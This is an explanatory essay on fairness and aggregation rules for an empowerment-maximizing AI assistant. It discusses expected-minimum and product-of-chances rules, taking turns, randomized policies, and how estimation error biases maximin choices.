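Peter Hammond objected that Diamond's argument leads to inconsistent decisions. If the coin lands in Ana's favor, opening her door would leave Ben with nothing, while another toss would again give each of them an expected bit. An assistant that re-plans at every step would therefore keep tossing and never open a door. Fleurbaey explains that Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal avoid this by letting decisions depend on the past. Their *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992) sets out axioms that leave room for fairness in prospects. In practice, an assistant can avoid the endless tossing by remembering that it has already tossed the coin.

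### The case for judging results

Fleurbaey's own argument starts from an observer who knows everything, including who will win the toss. This observer faces either (2, 0) or (0, 2), which an impartial observer considers equally good. We can therefore tell what the observer would conclude without knowing who wins, and Fleurbaey sees no reason not to adopt that conclusion. A coin toss resembles a sealed envelope that already contains the winner's name. Both people may feel they have a chance, but one is bound to lose.

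The argument doesn't apply to the master switch, because we can't tell whether the observer would foresee two winners or two losers. But both people get the same result either way, so the two approaches agree. Fleurbaey turns this reasoning into axioms. Only the expected minimum satisfies them together with continuity, a weak Pareto condition and a version of Hammond equity that permits ties. His leximin version averages the lowest figure across all possible results, then the second-lowest, and so on, and compares those averages in order.

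He does see some value in the coin. It guards against favoritism, since nobody can suspect that Ana won because she is related to someone important. Hope and worry before the toss can also affect how well people's lives go. These are good reasons to toss a coin when someone has to lose, but weaker reasons to choose it over the sure plan. Ana never has the 1 bit that the calculation assigns to her. If she loses, she has no say in her evening, which is the kind of outcome that made people want to protect the minimum. An assistant could therefore maximize the expected minimum and use the lowest expectation to break ties. It would choose the sure plan when one is available and toss a coin otherwise, although it would still have to remember the toss.

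The expected minimum is an awkward objective for software with many users. Suppose a million customers have 2 bits each, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything in an outage. If the outages are independent, about a thousand people lose everything and the expected minimum is practically 0. If the customers' assistants can only fail all at once, the expected minimum is 1.998 bits. Maximizing the expected minimum would therefore justify large sacrifices to synchronize the failures.

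Fleurbaey generally accepts this kind of result. People would rather have a small chance that everyone will win $10 than a certainty that one person will, and he thinks consistency requires the same attitude to losses. He makes an exception when many simultaneous losses do disproportionate harm. An outage could easily be such a case, because people whose assistants still work can help those whose assistants have failed. If the assistant's model leaves out that help, the expected minimum will make a dangerous design look safe.

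### A chance of having enough

Chance makes threshold rules ambiguous in the same way. If the threshold is 2 bits, Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of reaching it with either the coin or the master switch. But the chance that both reach it is 50% with the master switch and zero with the coin.

The difference grows with the size of the group. If each of 100 people has a 99% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that all of them do could be anything from 0 to 99%, and is about 37% if the risks are independent. A developer who promises each customer a 99% chance of enough options has therefore promised almost nothing about the chance that all of them will have enough.

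Mariotti and Veneziani (2016), in *Opportunities as chances*, defend maximizing the chance that everybody succeeds. They describe each person's opportunities by a probability of success, $p_i$, and rank profiles by the product

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n,$$

which equals the chance that everyone succeeds if the risks are independent. They derive the rule partly from a narrower version of the noninterference principle behind the headcount rule. It applies only when a misfortune cuts one person's chances by the same proportion under both plans.

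Alcantud and colleagues, including Mariotti and Veneziani, instead count the people whose chance of success is good enough. The table compares these rules. In it, success means having at least 2 bits, and an 80% chance of success is good enough.

| Chances for Ana, Ben and Chloe | Product | People with a good enough chance | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 90%, 90% | 0.243 | 2 | 30% |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.216 | 0 | 60% |

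The product narrowly favors the first row, but it would favor the second if Ana's chance in the first fell to 20%. It protects people with poor chances without giving them absolute priority, except that any profile in which someone's chance is zero ranks at the bottom. The sum rule, which in effect multiplies outcomes, has no such penalty for leaving someone without a choice.

If Ana is unconscious and has no chance under any plan, the product is zero for every plan and all plans tie. Mariotti and Veneziani offer a refinement that first counts the people with any chance and then multiplies only their chances, so the assistant can keep helping Ben and Chloe. But both versions still rank chances of one in a million, 1% and 1% above chances of 0, 90% and 90%.

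Multiplying people's chances of success can also mislead an assistant when their risks are connected, as they usually are for people in one house. In the coin example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the true joint chance is 0 because Ana and Ben can never both succeed. An assistant that can simulate the evening should calculate the joint chance directly.

### Taking turns

The same question arises when bits vary by day instead of by coin flip. Suppose one plan gives Ana 0 bits on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, and gives Ben 4 and then 0, so each averages 2 bits. Another plan gives both of them 1.5 bits every day. The first plan is better if the assistant averages each person's bits over time and then takes the lowest average, but the second is better if it takes the lowest figure each day and then averages those.

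Taking turns is better than tossing a coin because Ana actually gets 4 bits on Tuesday. Many participants in the drinks experiment seem to have judged repeated choices this way. But the case for taking turns also depends on what people lose while they wait. It is a sensible way to share a car, but not to decide who is locked in a bedroom each day.

Heitzig and Potham combine people first and then time. If $P_t$ is the score for everyone's power at time $t$, calculated with the inequality-aversion parameter $\xi$, their long-term score is

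$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_t \gamma_r^{\,t}\, 2^{-\eta P_t}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma_r$, which is below 1, gives later power less weight. The parameter $\eta$ sets how strongly the assistant avoids uneven power over time, and $\rho$ sets how strongly it avoids uncertain power. They also describe the reverse order, which first calculates a lifetime figure for each person from that person's bits $I_{h,t}$ and then combines the people:

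$$L_h = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_t \gamma_{rh}^{\,t}\, 2^{-\eta I_{h,t}}\Big)^{\rho}, \qquad L' = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi L_h}.$$

If we ignore the discount over two days, only one of $\xi$ and $\eta$ affects the choice between Ana and Ben's two plans, and the order determines which one. People-first picks taking turns if $\xi$ is below about 0.38, and time-first does so if $\eta$ is below the same value. In their 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham set $\xi$ to 1 and $\eta$ to 1.1, and with those values both orders pick the steady plan.

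A harder test compares taking turns with leaving Ana at 0 bits on both days while Ben has 4. People-first ties these plans at every setting, because each day one person has 0 bits and the other has 4, and the score ignores who is who. It therefore does not penalize excluding the same person forever, just as the expected minimum does not penalize giving Ana the door without a toss. With $\rho = 1$ and no discount, time-first ranks taking turns higher if $\xi$ is above 1, ties the two plans if $\xi$ is exactly 1, and ranks permanently excluding Ana higher if $\xi$ is below 1.

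Heitzig and Potham describe their reasons for people-first as mostly pragmatic. It produces a figure for humanity's power at each moment, which helps in comparing generations or comparing people with AI systems. That figure can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning or be used to limit an assistant pursuing another goal. People-first is also common in the economics of growth and climate, while welfare philosophy more often combines each person's life first. None of these reasons shows that people-first is fairer to housemates who live together for years. It makes more sense for generations that never meet, because they couldn't take turns anyway.

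Their parameters for time and chance also affect, as a side effect, how power is distributed between people. In their 2025 example, two people can both have 1 bit of power now and 2 bits later, or one can have 1 and then 2 while the other has 2 and then 1. They want the assistant to prefer the second arrangement because it keeps combined power steady, and at $\xi = 1$ the assistant does so whenever $\eta$ is above 1. But unlike the first arrangement, the second makes the two people unequal at every moment.

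Uncertainty aversion has the same effect in the doors example. If the assistant scores the results after the toss with $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all equal to 1, the coin, the master switch and opening Ana's door tie, and all three beat the sure plan of half a bit each. (The sure plan overtakes the coin once $\xi$ is above about 1.76.) Raising $\rho$ to 2 puts the coin ahead of the master switch, because the coin always produces the same combined power. A designer who raises $\rho$ to make the assistant cautious therefore makes it prefer certain exclusion for one person to a risk that both share. Ranking by the expected minimum gives the opposite preference, though raising $\rho$ would at least discourage synchronized outages.

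### Finding the best policy

Maximizing the lowest expected empowerment can require an assistant to choose at random. If it always opens the same person's door, the other person gets nothing, so the lowest expectation is zero. If Ben's door were worth 3 bits instead of 2 and Ana's were still worth 2, the best policy would open Ana's door 60% of the time and Ben's 40%, which would give each person an expected 1.2 bits.

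Choosing at random between policies can give a higher minimum than any of those policies gives alone. Maximizing the total never requires such a mixture, because its total lies between the totals of the policies in it. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that, for concave welfare functions, including sums weighted by rank, researchers who search only among deterministic policies may miss the fairest one, because random policies can reach combinations of returns that no deterministic policy can.

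When the rewards are fixed in advance, finding the best mixture is a standard problem. Let $d(s,a)$ be how often the assistant takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later occasions discounted, and let $r_i(s,a)$ be person $i$'s reward on each such occasion. The assistant then chooses the frequencies that make $z$ as large as possible, subject to

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \ge z \quad \text{for every person } i.$$

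The frequencies must also be consistent with how the world moves from one situation to the next. All these conditions are linear, so a linear program can solve the problem if the world has few enough situations to list. *FairDICE* (2025) uses the same frequencies to learn fair policies from stored data. It maximizes strictly concave functions of people's returns, such as the sum of their logarithms. Standard reinforcement learning does not apply to these functions. The expected minimum is easier to maximize if the assistant takes the minimum at each moment, because every situation then has a single score and ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

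Both methods assume that a situation is worth the same to Ana whatever the assistant does next, which is false for empowerment. Suppose the assistant controls Ana's lamp. She has 1 bit of empowerment if it always does what she asks. She also has 1 bit if it always does the opposite, once she realizes this, because she can ask for the reverse. But if it tosses a coin each time to decide whether to obey, she has 0 bits. A linear program that treated her bit as a fixed reward would predict 1 bit for the coin-tossing assistant. She would keep the bit if the assistant tossed the coin only once and told her the result, so empowerment depends on when the assistant randomizes and whether people know the outcome.

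Heitzig and Potham note that the assistant's policy affects its own reward, and compare this to performative reinforcement learning, which studies such problems. In a small world that never returns to an earlier situation, they solve the problem by working backward from the end, so they have already fixed the assistant's later actions when they evaluate a situation. In worlds with loops, there may be more than one solution.

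For larger worlds, their 2025 method first learns a model of how people behave, then learns people's power and the assistant's policy together. They expected the first phase to converge reliably but were less sure about the second. They also point out that the assistant can calculate the long-term score one step at a time only if $\rho = 1$, so a designer who wants a different attitude to uncertainty has to give up the most convenient way of computing the score.

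### When the lowest figure is a mistake

An assistant has to estimate how empowered people are, and the minimum is unusually sensitive to errors in those estimates. Suppose 100 people all have 4 bits of empowerment, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a bit. The lowest estimate will on average be about 2.75 bits, which is 2.5 standard deviations too low. The assistant will give priority to the person with that estimate, who is no worse off than anybody else. If it measures again with fresh errors, it will probably pick someone different.

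| Number of equally empowered people | Average error in the lowest estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.85 |
| 10 | −1.54 |
| 100 | −2.51 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 |

The errors also hide people who need help. If one of the 100 is one standard deviation below everyone else, that person has the lowest estimate only about 8% of the time. At two standard deviations below, this rises to only about a third of the time.

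Measurement errors also bias the choice between plans. Suppose a familiar plan gives each of 100 people 4 bits, and the errors in the assistant's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. A new plan would give each person 5 bits, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The lowest estimate is about 3.75 bits under both plans, so a maximin assistant rates them about equally, even though the new plan would give everyone twice as many outcomes. The sum rule has no such bias because positive and negative errors tend to cancel.

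Heitzig and Potham's graded rule lies between them. Measurement errors with a standard deviation of half a bit make a large group of equally empowered people look about 0.09 bits worse off at $\xi = 1$ and 0.26 bits worse off at $\xi = 3$, compared with 1.25 bits for the minimum of 100 people. These errors affect threshold rules mainly when people are near the threshold. If the threshold is 3 bits and all 100 people have 3.5, the assistant will wrongly place about 16 of them below it, but if they all have 5 bits, it will almost never misplace anyone.

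These figures depend on the errors being independent. An error that raises or lowers everyone's estimate equally doesn't change who is lowest. But an error that affects one kind of person, such as wheelchair users, can mislead the assistant for years, and measuring again won't remove it. Heitzig and Potham have their assistant choose higher-scoring actions more often, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring one, partly because its model may be wrong. This limits how far the assistant exploits an error but doesn't correct the estimates.

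If errors are independent, the simplest remedy is to measure the apparently worst-off people again before taking anything from others. The new estimates are unbiased because the assistant did not use them to select those people. Designers can also move every estimate toward the group average, moving the least reliable ones furthest. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this doesn't change who appears to have the least, but it reduces how much the assistant thinks that person lacks. If reliability varies, it can make people whose lives the assistant understands poorly look closer to average than they are.
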